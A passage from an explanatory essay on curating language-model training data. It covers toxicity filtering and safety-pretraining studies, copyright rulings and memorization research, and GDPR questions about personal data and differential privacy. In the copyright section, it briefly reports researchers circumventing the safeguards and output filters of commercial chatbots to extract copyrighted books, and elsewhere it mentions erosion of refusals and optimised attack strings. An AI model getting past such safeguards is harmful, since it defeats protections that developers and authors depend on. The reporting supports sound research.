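A value of 0 means the feature is independent of all the others, and 1 means it lies on the same line as another feature. Suppose toxicity and medicine overlap by 0.6. Steering the model 5 units away from toxicity then also moves it 3 units along the direction for medicine, which may worsen its answers to patients. With an overlap of 0.1, the side effect is only 0.5 units.

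Their hypothesis is that features with few examples in the training data get the worst overlaps. To test it, they built a toy model with 4 dimensions and gave it 12 artificial features to learn. For N features in M dimensions, the largest overlap is at least

√((N − M) / ((N − 1) × M))

which is 0.43 in this case, so some overlap was unavoidable. They made one group of features rarer than the others and trained the model ten times on each mixture. The rare features were highly entangled. As the researchers added examples, the entanglement fell sharply towards the average for the other features, about 0.8.

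By analogy, a corpus with very little abuse would leave the model's representation of toxicity overlapping with those of unrelated subjects, and adding abuse would reduce the overlap. The more accurate probes fit this explanation, but Li and colleagues measured entanglement only in the toy model. In the OLMo models they measured how well probes could detect toxicity, which is related but not the same, so the mechanism is plausible but unproven.

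There are also reasons to be cautious about applying the main result. The models were small and were trained on about a thousandth as much data as Reflection AI's Beam. All the added abuse came from 4chan, which has a distinctive style, so what counts as "toxicity" in these models may partly be that style. And 10% is much more abuse than a developer would get by not filtering. Mendu and colleagues classed 4.1% of Common Crawl pages as toxic, and over half of those were sexual. The smallest amount of 4chan data that Li and colleagues added was 5%, so their experiment provides little evidence about the lower amounts involved in most real decisions.

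### Rewriting instead of deleting

A developer can also keep the subject matter of a toxic page and change how the page treats it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). A language model rewrote pages with scores of 1 to 3 to explain why the content was sensitive. For example, a page describing a postcard of a lynching in Minnesota became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what lynchings were. The researchers turned pages with scores of 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then turned those dialogues into short educational articles about the ethics involved.

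They trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on different combinations of this material, then gave all of them standard post-training, including practice at refusing. At that point every model refused almost all harmful requests. The researchers next trained the models a little further on harmless mathematics problems, because even harmless training can erode refusals, and counted how often each one complied with harmful requests:

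| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Score 0 plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same plus moral education | 20.0% |

Filtering alone made results slightly worse, but each kind of new text improved them. General ability stayed about the same in every version tested.

A last addition lowered the figure to about 8%. The researchers scattered a special marker through unsafe passages during pretraining, so the model learned to predict the marker near harmful content. When the model later wrote an answer, a search procedure compared several continuations at each step and discarded the half most likely to lead to the marker. When the researchers added the marker only in post-training, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded.

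These results are weaker evidence about toxic text than they may seem. The test counted how often models complied with many kinds of harmful requests, not how often they used insults or slurs. The safety scale also gives the same score to very different pages. A page can score 4 for slurs or for detailed financial advice that might cause losses, and 5 for hate speech or for publishing someone's personal information, so it is impossible to tell how much of the rise from 38.8 to 43.8% came from the absence of abusive text.

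The broad scale could also lead to the wrong treatment. A leaked medical record would score 5 for its breach of privacy, so it would become a refusal dialogue. According to the instructions for writing these dialogues, the user's request should include problematic elements of the original page. This is reasonable for a hateful page, but for the medical record it could copy the patient's details into the new text.

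*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* examines whether the timing of this material matters. The researchers, some of whom had worked on the earlier study, trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens. They introduced the mixture with rewritten pages and refusals at the start of training, after 20%, after 60%, or never, and used only safe pages until then.

With ordinary text generation, the safest pretrained models were those that switched 20% or 60% of the way through, and the least safe was the model that saw only safe pages. After further training on mathematics, switching at 20% worked best. With the search procedure that avoids the marker, starting at once was generally better, perhaps because the model had longer to learn what the marker meant. Starting at once also made it easier for a probe to tell safe from harmful text. But under attack by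 optimised strings of text, the search procedure worked best on models that had switched at 20% or 60%.

A model that switches later is also trained on less of the new material, so the effects of timing and quantity are hard to separate. The researchers respond that more of the material did not consistently make models safer, which suggests that timing has some separate effect. They hypothesize that a model may learn about safety better once it has learned the basics of language and the world, but they have not tested this.

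### When to filter

Filtering out toxic text makes most sense for a pretrained model that people will use without post-training, because no later step will make its output less toxic. Mendu and colleagues gave six pretrained models the openings of web pages and had them continue the text. When the opening was not toxic, about 12% of the continuations still were. The researchers had cut the pages at points likely to lead to toxic text, so the rate in normal use is probably lower, but it may still be too high for a program that suggests the next sentence in an email.

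The case is less clear for a post-trained open-weight model. Users can undo safeguards added after pretraining, which is a reason to filter the pretraining data. But filtering may not be the best protection, since Maini and colleagues' models held up better when their training data included rewritten pages and refusals than when it contained only safe text. This fits the hypothesis that filtering can keep knowledge out of a model but does not reliably prevent a tendency.

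A developer who controls both post-training and how people use the model has less reason to filter strictly. A moderate threshold removes much of the worst text with modest drawbacks, and a model intended for moderating forums may need more abuse in its data. Pornography is probably a separate matter, because it makes up much of the toxic text in Common Crawl, a list of adult sites can remove a lot of it with little effort, and the benefits that Li and colleagues found came from forum posts. Whatever the threshold, the developer should check a sample of the deleted pages for court judgments, survivors' accounts and minority dialects, because the percentage removed doesn't show how many of these were deleted.

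## Copyrighted works

A toxicity classifier can look for abuse in the words of a page, but a copyright filter would find little evidence there. Whether a developer may use a text depends on who wrote it, where the developer got the copy, what licence covers it and what the developer does with it. The law also treats that use as several separate acts, and a developer may be entitled to do one but not another.

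### Why the words are not enough

In the United States and most other countries, authors get copyright automatically when they write something original, so the abusive forum post, the virus paper and the story about a deceptive AI are probably under copyright along with the novel, as is most of the recent web. The legal risk depends on whether the developer has permission or a legal excuse, which can differ between two identical files. If a developer buys one copy of a novel and downloads another from a pirate site, a model learns the same from both. A quality filter would probably keep both, since books tend to score well. A search for copyright notices wouldn't separate them either, because the bought copy has a notice too and a pirate can delete the one in the other copy.

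Copyright protects only expression, so anyone may report the temperature at which an enzyme stops working, even if they learned it from a paper whose sentences they may not copy. It is harder to tell what is protected when a text does little more than restate something that is free to use.

Ross Intelligence, a startup, used thousands of headnotes from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service, to train a competing search engine. Headnotes are short editorial summaries that Westlaw puts above court opinions. Nobody owns the opinions, and Ross argued that the headnotes were too close to them to deserve protection. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, ruled against Ross. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, held that the headnotes have enough of a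 "creative spark" to be protected. According to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026), the editors had to choose which legal point to cover, which facts to include and how to phrase them.

To establish copying, the trial judge compared each headnote with the opinion it summarized and with the question that Ross's contractor had written for the training data. For 2,243 headnotes, the question was so close to the headnote and so far from the opinion that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. Detecting this required the headnotes and opinions as well as the training data.

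Critics think the court protected too much. Authors Alliance argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the judges misapplied the merger doctrine. Under that doctrine, copyright does not protect the wording of an idea that can be stated in only a few ways, because doing so would in effect protect the idea itself.

### Acquiring and training

A developer may infringe copyright by acquiring a copy of a book, training on it, storing whatever the model retained in its parameters, or letting the model produce output that resembles the book. The usual American defence is fair use. Judges consider, among other things, whether the new use is transformative, meaning that it serves a different purpose from the original, and whether it harms the market for the original.

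*Bartz v. Anthropic* is the clearest authority on how developers may acquire copyrighted books for training. Anthropic had bought and scanned many books and had also downloaded millions from pirate libraries. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup held that training on the books and scanning the purchased ones were fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, to settle the claims over the pirated copies. Those claims did not depend on whether its model had reproduced any text from the books. Because of the settlement, no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

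Two days after Alsup's decision, Judge Vince Chhabria also found training on books to be fair use, in *Kadrey v. Meta*. But Lemley and Cooper (2026) point out in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that he emphasised how little evidence the authors suing Meta had offered of harm to the market for their books. Authors with better evidence might win. Chhabria also treated Meta's downloads from pirate libraries as a step in training, while Alsup treated Anthropic's pirated library as a separate use, so the judges disagree on whether downloading and training are one act or two. PYMNTS's *Courts Split on Whether AI Training Is Fair Use* (2026) says that two San Francisco judges reached opposite rulings. If it means these two, it overstates the split, because both found the training itself to be fair use.

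The U.S. Copyright Office takes a broader view of market harm, arguing that a model can damage an author's market by filling it with competing books, even if none of them copies anything. Lemley and Cooper answer that existing cases reject this theory, because a new product that competes lawfully may take sales from the original without being unfair.

The Third Circuit also ruled against the developer on fair use in the Ross case. Ross's contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, labelled from "great" to "irrelevant". The program learned from these memos which passages answer which questions, and it never showed users a headnote. The court still found that this was not fair use, because Ross had trained the program to compete with Westlaw. TechSpot reports that the court called the use "minimally transformative at best".

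The ruling is limited because Ross's program was not generative, only returning passages from existing opinions, and because the appeal covered two questions in a case the trial court had only partly decided. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect tests of its reasoning in pending AI cases almost immediately. In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, Kevin Madigan (2026), who writes for a group that represents copyright owners, argues that the reasoning threatens chatbot developers too. The comparison is imperfect because a general chatbot is a less obvious substitute for one novel than Ross's search engine was for Westlaw. But developers can no longer safely assume that training is lawful whenever the output contains none of the copied text.

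### How much of a book a model retains

Even if training was lawful, an author may object to what the model retained. Researchers usually study this through extraction, getting a model to output text it has memorized. Many of the methods come from privacy research. Carlini (2025), in *privacy copyright and generative models*, complains that lawyers cite his papers to argue both that models violate copyright and that they don't. He wrote those papers about problems such as a hospital releasing a model trained on patient data. Any leaked record is a failure for the hospital, but an author has to show that the model retained a particular book, so an average over all the training data is of little use. Published averages range from 0.1% to 10%, depending on the model and the method.

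In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues measured memorization book by book. They tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that Meta used to train its Llama models.

The most extreme result came from Llama 3.1 70B, which generated a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages of the first Harry Potter novel, starting from a few words of the book. The sections the researchers compared in detail differed mostly in formatting and American spellings, and the match was 99.2% by a simple measure of similarity. The model also generated hundreds of pages of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Two earlier Llama models of similar size had memorized much less of these books.

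The researchers got the opposite result with *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, one of the writers who sued Meta. The book was also in Llama's training data, but when the researchers gave the model the book's first few sentences, it wrote a different story with some of the right characters, and no attempt came close to the real text. Repetition is known to increase memorization, and Harry Potter is probably quoted and reposted far more often, which might explain the difference.

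Chance does not explain the copying. The researchers also tested the models on books published after training, such as later volumes in the same series. The probability of a model producing a given passage from one of these books word for word was between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻¹⁶. A passage that a model produces once in a thousand attempts is therefore at least ten trillion times more likely to appear than a passage from a book the model has never seen.

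Commercial language models also retain text from books. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) extracted long parts of copyrighted books from four of them. The researchers had to circumvent the safeguards of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but not those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. All four models are now old, so the results may not apply to today's systems.

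These tests can prove that a model memorized a passage, but a failed test does not rule out memorization, because a better method may succeed later. They also take a lot of computing time. According to Lemley and Cooper, testing about 0.1% of Books3 on Llama models took more than a year of GPU time. At that rate, testing the whole collection would take more than a thousand years of GPU time.

### Whether the weights contain a copy

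In November 2025, courts in Munich and London differed on whether a model is itself a copy of its training data. The Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, and found that OpenAI's model contained copies of song lyrics, which also appeared in its output. That decision is under appeal. In London, the High Court ruled that Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs. The court noted that the model's weights do not directly store the pixels of the training images and that a single image has only a limited effect on the weights.

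The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because they concerned different models, media and evidence. A model might well have memorized a famous lyric but not an ordinary stock photograph. No American court had decided the question when Lemley and Cooper wrote.

Lemley and Cooper predict that American courts will find that a model contains a copy of a work only where the work is straightforward to extract. (Lemley has represented the defendants in both *Bartz* and *Kadrey*.) Under the Copyright Act, a copy is a material object in which a work is "fixed", meaning stable enough for someone to perceive, reproduce or communicate it for more than a moment. The definition also requires the author's authority, so on a literal reading no unauthorised copy could exist. Courts have ignored this flaw, and Lemley and Cooper take it as a reason to look at the law's purpose as well as its wording.

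A stored work counts as a copy regardless of its format. A compressed music file is a copy of a song even though nobody can point to the melody in it, so model weights, which are only numbers, could also contain a copy of a work.

A machine does not contain a work just because it could produce it. Microsoft Word has everything needed to write *Hamlet*, but nobody would say the play is in Word, because a user would have to type it in. Lemley and Cooper also discuss *No Man's Sky*, a video game that generates each planet when a player arrives. They expect a court would say the unvisited planets are not in the game.

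Whether a model legally contains a book therefore depends roughly on how much a user has to supply to get the book out. Llama 3.1 70B can generate the first Harry Potter novel from only a few words, and can do so identically every time. Lemley and Cooper think a court would probably call that a copy, or at least a near-perfect blueprint for one. *Sandman Slim* is probably not in the model in any legal sense.

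The difficult cases are in between. If a model produces a passage with probability p on each attempt, the chance of getting it at least once in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a passage, a user would need about 700 attempts to have an even chance of getting it. Lemley and Cooper lean towards saying that such a model contains the ingredients of a copy but not a copy itself. The other 999 outputs were not stored in the model ready-made, so it seems odd to say that the thousandth was.

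They also give a reason to doubt this. Each of the other outputs might have a probability of only 1 in 100 million, which would make the memorized passage far more likely than any of them. Software that searches for the most likely continuation, instead of picking words partly at random, may then return the passage every time, so whether the model seems to contain a copy would depend on how someone runs it.

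Some legal scholars think Lemley and Cooper are too quick to conclude that models contain copies. Haviv and colleagues compare extraction to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan, which produces a recognisable image only after a separate program interprets the signals. Lemley and Cooper reply that extraction involves no separate program, since the model itself generates the text. Oren Bracha argues that copyright should not cover copies that communicate nothing to anyone. Lemley and Cooper sympathise with this as policy, but note that American courts have protected unpublished letters and have generally rejected the idea that a copy must communicate something.

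The opposite criticism is that their test finds too few copies. The Copyright Office holds that anything the weights contain is a fixed copy because the weights themselves are fixed. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, argue that changing how a model picks its words affects how often memorized text appears but not how much of it is in the model. Cooper, who co-wrote both papers, can hold both views because one concerns memorization in the technical sense and the other concerns the legal definition of a copy. The result is still awkward because the publication of a better extraction method could make a model a copy of a book without any change to its weights, and its developer could not have known this when releasing it.

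Lemley and Cooper accept that the answer may change in this way, but they call this unsatisfying and would prefer a rule about output alone. Similarly, Google asked regulators to "address outputs, not inputs" in a June 2026 paper quoted by PYMNTS.

Whether a model's weights contain copies of copyrighted works matters most to developers of open-weight models. If the weights contain a copy of a novel, everyone who downloads them makes another copy. A company that keeps its model on its own servers makes far fewer copies, although Lemley and Cooper see no good policy reason to treat it more leniently. Courts can also order the destruction of infringing copies, and *The New York Times* has asked for this in its case against Microsoft and OpenAI. A developer could still argue that the copy in the model is fair use, for much the same reasons it would give for training.

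### Output, and the mouse nobody collected

Courts judge output by whether it is substantially similar to the original work, so changing some punctuation is no defence. American judges have allowed *The New York Times* to pursue claims that chatbot output resembles its articles, but have rejected the broader theory that everything a model produces infringes the works it trained on.

Output can also resemble a work that the developer took care to leave out, like the Mickey Mouse that the image generator CommonCanvas can draw after training only on openly licensed photos. A photographer who takes a picture of a child with a Mickey doll can license the picture, but has no right to license Disney's character. A check of every file's licence would therefore find nothing wrong. (The legal risk depends on the drawing, since the earliest version of Mickey, from 1928, is now in the public domain in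 the United States.)

In this case, filtering the photos by content would work better than filtering them by licence, because the problem is what they show. The same problem can arise with a famous novel, since openly licensed reviews and fan pages can reproduce parts of its content.

### Which treatment helps with which act

| Treatment | Acquiring | Training | Copy in the weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
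| Licence | Yes | Yes | If the terms cover it | If the terms cover it |
| Honouring opt-outs | For sites that opt out | For sites that opt out | Partly | Partly |
| Deduplication | No | No | Reduces memorization | Reduces copying |
| Training against exact recall | No | No | Reduces memorization | Reduces copying |
| Output filter | No | No | Perhaps as a defence | Reduces copying |

A licence is the only treatment that can cover all four acts, but no developer could license everything. Lemley and Cooper cite Pamela Samuelson's argument that each book adds such a small and uncertain amount to a model's value that negotiating with every author would cost too much. Licensing only the memorized books isn't practical either, because of the cost of identifying them. A developer can realistically license large collections from publishers and record the source and terms of every file when collecting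 it. Without that record, no later test of the text or the model can show whether a copy was lawful.

A website's operator usually opts out by posting a file that contains a request for crawlers to stay away. A developer who honours the request neither acquires nor trains on that site's copy of a work. But the operator may not be the work's author. A novelist can opt out on her own website, but the operator of a pirate site that carries her novel is unlikely to do the same. An opt-out also doesn't affect a model that a developer has already trained.

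Deduplication leaves one copy in place, so a developer who pirated that copy is still liable. Deduplication can reduce memorization, but popular books survive in excerpts and quotations that a search for whole duplicates misses. Liu and colleagues' models could still finish many deleted passages until the researchers also deleted partial matches. Deduplication also may not help with a character such as Mickey Mouse, because a thousand different photos of him are not duplicates.

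Developers can also change the training procedure so that a model learns from a text without learning to recite it. A method called goldfish loss skips some tokens when calculating the model's prediction error, so the model never learns to predict those tokens from that text. It has to skip the same tokens in every copy of a passage, or the model would learn them from another copy.

Suppose the method skips one token in four, and the model can guess a skipped token correctly 70% of the time from its general knowledge of the language. A passage of 50 tokens has about 12 skipped ones, so the chance of reciting it perfectly is 0.7¹², or about 1.4%. But the model would get only three or four tokens wrong on average, if one mistake did not lead to others. An output that matches 46 of the 50 tokens may still be substantially similar to the original, so a method could pass a test of exact recall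 and still leave much of the legal risk. Lemley and Cooper doubt that developers can eliminate memorization, and warn that trying to might harm the model in other ways.

Near access-freeness, a proposed mathematical guarantee against copying, requires that a model be not much more likely to produce any given output than a model that never had access to the copyrighted work. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) shows that a model can meet this condition and still enable a user who knows nothing about the training data to reproduce some of it word for word, partly because the guarantee does not cover several prompts in a row. The paper proposes a replacement that protects only "blameless" users, meaning those who do not themselves induce the copying, so it does not cover someone who deliberately tries to extract a novel.

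An output filter compares what a model has written with a collection of protected texts and blocks close matches. This is suppression, so it leaves the weights unchanged and does little for open-weight models. In their experiments, Ahmed and colleagues got past the content filters of all four commercial systems.

A filter might still help a developer defend the copy in the weights. American courts disregard trivial copying, and they consider, among other things, how easily people can observe the copied work. For example, a film may show a whole artwork briefly in the background without infringing. Lemley and Cooper suggest that a court might treat a memorized book the same way if safeguards make it very hard to extract. No court has yet applied this rule to a model, and the defence usually fails in other cases, so a developer would be unwise to rely on it.

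## Personal data

Data protection law gives rights to the people a text is about, even when someone else owns the copyright. For example, a patient has rights over the facts about them in a journalist's article. Those rights last as long as someone holds the data, so a developer can't satisfy them with a single cleaning step before training.

### What counts as personal data

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), information is personal data if it relates to an identified or identifiable human being. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, explains both halves of this definition in *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for public consultation.

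Information can relate to a person through its content, its purpose or its effect. A medical record relates to the patient because it describes him. The value of a house relates to its owner if the tax office uses it to work out her taxes. Location data that a taxi firm collects to plan routes relates to the drivers if it also shows when they take breaks.

A person is identifiable if someone can distinguish them from other people by means that someone is reasonably likely to use. This doesn't require a name. In one of the EDPB's examples, many people on a street are wearing black suits and many are walking dogs, but only one is doing both, so that combination identifies the person. Data can still count as anonymous if the chance of identification is above zero but insignificant in practice.

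Redaction tools use a much narrower definition. They typically look for text with a recognisable form, such as a phone number or an email address, and some also use a small model to spot names. Developers often call the information these tools look for "personally identifiable information" (PII). In *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), the data protection authority of Hamburg, Germany, points out that this term comes from American laws and does not mean the same as "personal data" under the GDPR.

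Some text, such as a politician's voting record, is personal data but not something a developer should delete. Even if a tool replaced her name with a blank, anyone could find it again by looking up who voted that way on those dates, so the record is still personal data. Because it reveals political opinions, it also belongs to a special category, along with health data, that organisations may use only under certain exceptions. One exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) states that data do not meet this condition merely because the public can access them. Votes cast in an open session probably do meet it, but a leaked party membership would not. Developers also have good reason to keep her record in the corpus, since voters may want to ask a chatbot about it.

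The second case is a patient who posts on a health forum as "bluebird72". She mentions a rare disease, her job as a school librarian and the name of her small town. A redaction tool may find nothing to remove, yet a neighbour could easily recognise her. Whether the post is personal data can depend on who holds it. The EDPB gives the example of a hospital that sends patient records without identifying details to an independent research institute. In that example, the question is whether the institute could identify anyone. But when an EU court considered a press release, it took into account that investigative journalists would read it. A public chatbot is probably more like the press release, because its users may include the patient's neighbours.

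A home address in a public register is the easiest of the three for a redaction tool to find. The tool would probably also remove the address of the town hall, which is not about any particular person. Public information is not necessarily free to use, and the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), also a draft, list public registers among the sources likely to contain personal data. The EDPB suggests that developers leave out whole websites that by their nature contain certain kinds of data. For a register of home addresses, this would be simpler and more reliable than redacting every entry.

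### Rights that continue after training

A developer can filter out toxic text once, but requests about personal data can arrive years after a model has been trained. Under the GDPR, people can ask an organisation what data it holds about them, have errors corrected and, with exceptions, have the data erased. In California, according to Cooper and colleagues, a business has 45 days to answer a deletion request and can extend this to 90. That is plenty of time to delete an entry from a database, but retraining a large model for every request would be impractical. A developer could collect many requests and retrain once, although the first person to ask might then wait a long time.

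The developer also has to find the data. If a man called John Smith asks for erasure, the developer must find the pages about him, including any that use only his nickname, and leave the pages about other John Smiths alone. Cooper and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with photographs, where the developer must decide whether to delete only pictures of the person alone or also family photos and pictures with him in the background.

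Correcting personal data is different from deleting it. If a web page wrongly states that a nurse lost her licence, replacing the page with an accurate one may help her more than deleting it. Editing the corpus won't change a model that has already learned the false claim. Cooper and colleagues suggest that correction could mean retraining the model with the accurate version.

All these rights depend on people knowing that a developer has their data. Developers normally have to tell them, but the EDPB accepts that a developer who scrapes the web may not have to inform each person if this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The patient on the health forum may therefore never learn that a developer has her data.

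Search engines faced a similar problem earlier. In 2019, the Court of Justice of the European Union required Google to hide certain results from searches in Europe on a person's name, but not necessarily to delete the underlying data. In *GC & Others*, the court also gave search engines some flexibility over sensitive data, and the EDPB now suggests that similar reasoning may cover sensitive data that a developer's crawler picks up by accident. Privacy World's *Regulating the irreversible* (2026) objects that a search engine can verifiably remove a result for one person on request, whereas a developer can't remove one person's data from a trained model in the same way and can only filter the output.

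The objection is strongest for open-weight models, which anyone can run without the filter. It is weaker for a chatbot on a company's own servers, where filtering is more like hiding a search result, which also leaves the original page online. But a name-based filter is easier to get round than a missing search result, because a user can describe the person without naming them. The company may also have to keep the patient's details to recognise and block them, which is awkward if she asked the company to erase them.

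### Whether a model contains personal data

If a model itself contains personal data, people may be able to make data protection requests about the model, and anyone who stores or shares it needs a legal basis. European regulators have disagreed about whether models contain personal data.

Hamburg's data protection authority concluded in July 2024 that a language model does not contain personal data. It argued that a model breaks text into tokens and learns only how they relate to one another. The name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and none of these fragments refers to anyone. An identifier such as a library card number is different because it exists to point to one person. On this view, people can demand access, correction or erasure for a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not for the model. Denmark's regulator had taken a similar position, comparing a model to a statistical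 report.

The EDPB disagreed five months later, in reply to questions from the Irish regulator. It found that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if they no longer look like the original text. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two things are both very unlikely:

- that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model
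- that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident

Regulators should judge case by case whether a model is anonymous, considering all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify people from it. Some models can never count as anonymous, such as one trained to imitate a particular person's voice.

The argument about tokens is the weakest part of Hamburg's case. A computer stores an ordinary medical record as numbers too, and none of them means anything alone. Hamburg replies that a model differs from an encrypted file because no key can turn its parameters back into the whole training set. But a single recovered record is enough to harm a patient, even if the rest of the training set can't be recovered.

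The Hamburg DPA also argues that extraction takes so much skill and effort that it may not count as a means anyone is reasonably likely to use. It adds that a model's output may match its training data by coincidence, so an attacker needs access to that data to check. This is a better argument, although a blackmailer may not care whether the output is verified. The argument also depends on the state of the art, and researchers have since extracted long passages of books from two commercial chatbots without needing to bypass their safeguards. Those books were probably far more common in the training data than any leaked medical record, so the DPA could still be right about most private individuals.

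The EDPB's test has the opposite problem. A general chatbot may be unable to pass it. According to Clyde & Co's *Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection* (2025), the likelihood of identification must be insignificant for every person in the training data, so data about one public figure could stop the whole model from counting as anonymous. The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) notes that ChatGPT can name the head of Switzerland's data protection authority. Probably no useful general chatbot is anonymous by the EDPB's standard.

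VISCHER takes a position in between. It treats the prompt as the means of identification, so whether a model counts as anonymous depends on which prompts people are likely to use in a given application. The same model might count as anonymous in a tool that only sorts invoices, but not in a chatbot that answers questions about people.

The dispute also affects companies that use a model another developer trained unlawfully. Hamburg's authority holds that the developer's violation does not make the companies' use unlawful. The EDPB agrees if the model is truly anonymous. If it is not, a company should appropriately check how the developer obtained the data, and the developer's violation may affect whether the company's use is lawful.

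### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. The case did not concern AI models, but its reasoning could help a company that uses a model and cannot realistically identify anyone in the training data. It is less likely to help the developer of an open-weight model. The EDPB's draft guidelines, which take the ruling into account, would treat data as personal for the sender too if the sender is reasonably likely to pass them to someone who may be able to identify the people concerned.

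Two months later, the European Commission proposed a narrower definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Under the proposal, data that could be used to identify someone would not always count as personal. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council, which represents the member states, agreed on October 21, 2026 to keep the existing definition. The EDPB had also opposed the change.

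The Council did support a new Article 88bis, which would let developers use personal data to develop and run AI on the basis of "legitimate interest", without needing consent. Developers often rely on this basis already, but they have to show that they need the data and that their interest outweighs the rights of the people concerned. The campaign group noyb argues in *EU Member States approve “digital expropriation” of Europeans for AI companies* that the new text would in effect assume that companies' interests outweigh those rights. The Council's text mentions people's right to object, but noyb replies that this right would apply anyway.

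KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) describes the article less dramatically, as writing a common but disputed practice into law. The text is still a negotiating position, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027. If the article passes, it will cover whether a developer may use the data, but regulators will still have to decide whether the finished model contains any.

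### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a way of training a model so that no single record can affect it much. A training procedure A, which involves some randomness, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and for every set R of possible models,

Pr[A(D) is in R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) is in R] + δ

The formula resembles the one Triantafillou and colleagues use for untraining, but this guarantee exists from the start and covers every record, so the patient doesn't have to ask for anything and the developer doesn't have to know which record is hers.

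The usual method limits how far any one document can move the model's parameters at each training step, then adds enough random noise to hide one document's contribution. More noise gives a smaller ε (epsilon), which means stronger protection. A second number, δ (delta), allows for a small probability that the guarantee fails, and developers set it extremely low. If ε and δ are both zero, a document has no effect on the model.

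Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that a patient's record was in the training data, and then studies the model. Leaving δ aside, ε limits how confident the attacker can reasonably become:

| ε | Largest change in the odds (e^ε) | Highest probability after studying the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 6.9% |
| 10 | 22,026 times | 99.6% |

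These are upper limits, and a real attacker may learn much less. But at ε = 10, the formula alone provides almost no reassurance.

The developer has to choose what counts as one record, and for web text this is usually a document or a passage of fixed length. Suppose ten documents mention the patient's diagnosis and the developer has set ε = 1 per document. To compare the model with one that never saw the diagnosis, we have to remove all ten documents. Each removal can change the probabilities by a factor of e, so removing all ten can change them by a factor of e¹⁰. The patient's effective ε is therefore 10, not 1, which moves her from the second row of the table to the last. The allowance for failure grows even faster, to about 12,800 times δ.

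Deduplication helps if the ten documents are copies, but not if ten people have each told the story in their own words. A better solution is to treat everything about one person as a single record. This is possible for messages from an app, where each user has an account. On the web, nothing connects the leaked medical record to the posts by "bluebird72", and a developer who tried to connect them would have to identify the patient first.

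Google's VaultGemma, a small open-weight language model from 2025, was trained with differential privacy from the beginning. Its formal guarantee covers passages of fixed length, so someone whose details appear in many passages is less protected. The noise added during training also makes the model considerably less capable, and Google compared its performance with that of ordinary models several years older.

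Cooper and colleagues mention that some people think a developer who uses differential privacy would not need to remove anyone's data later. This may be reasonable if the patient is afraid of a leak, but it doesn't address her complaint if she never agreed to the use of her record.

### Why it cannot remove hazardous knowledge

Differential privacy hides what is particular to one record and keeps what many records share. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each document can shift a parameter by at most 1 unit and that the added noise is typically about 20 units. One patient's record has too small an effect to distinguish from the noise. But if 500 papers on the same enzyme each shift the parameter by 1 unit in the same direction, the total is 500 units, and the model learns the temperature at which the enzyme stops working.

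Differential privacy is useful because it lets a model learn patterns shared across many records. A model that lost all of them would know no grammar or medicine. But the model can learn widely shared dangerous facts too. If 500 papers describe a technique for growing a virus, the model can learn it while meeting a strict privacy guarantee for each paper. A developer could add enough noise to hide all 500, but the model would then also lose harmless facts with similar support. The method might hide a step that appears in only one paper, but it would do so because the step is rare, whether or not it is dangerous. A low ε is therefore good evidence that the model protects a patient's record, but almost no evidence that it hasn't learned how to grow the virus.

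### Harms that survive deletion

Deleting a person's data does not prevent a model from drawing correct conclusions about them. Suppose a user mentions that a colleague takes lithium and asks what condition she might have. The model can suggest bipolar disorder because it has learned from medical texts what lithium usually treats. The colleague need not appear in the training data, and differential privacy would not prevent the inference, since the connection is common knowledge in medicine. Removing that knowledge would make the model less useful to doctors and patients.

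Cooper et al. distinguish between storing a guess about a person and being able to make one. If a company stores the guess in a profile of the colleague, it has created new data that it can delete, and California's privacy regulators treat such inferences as personal information. If the model can only make the guess, there is nothing to delete, and suppressing the answer is more appropriate. A filter can do this only roughly, because a user's question about a named colleague looks much like one a worried relative or a nurse would ask.

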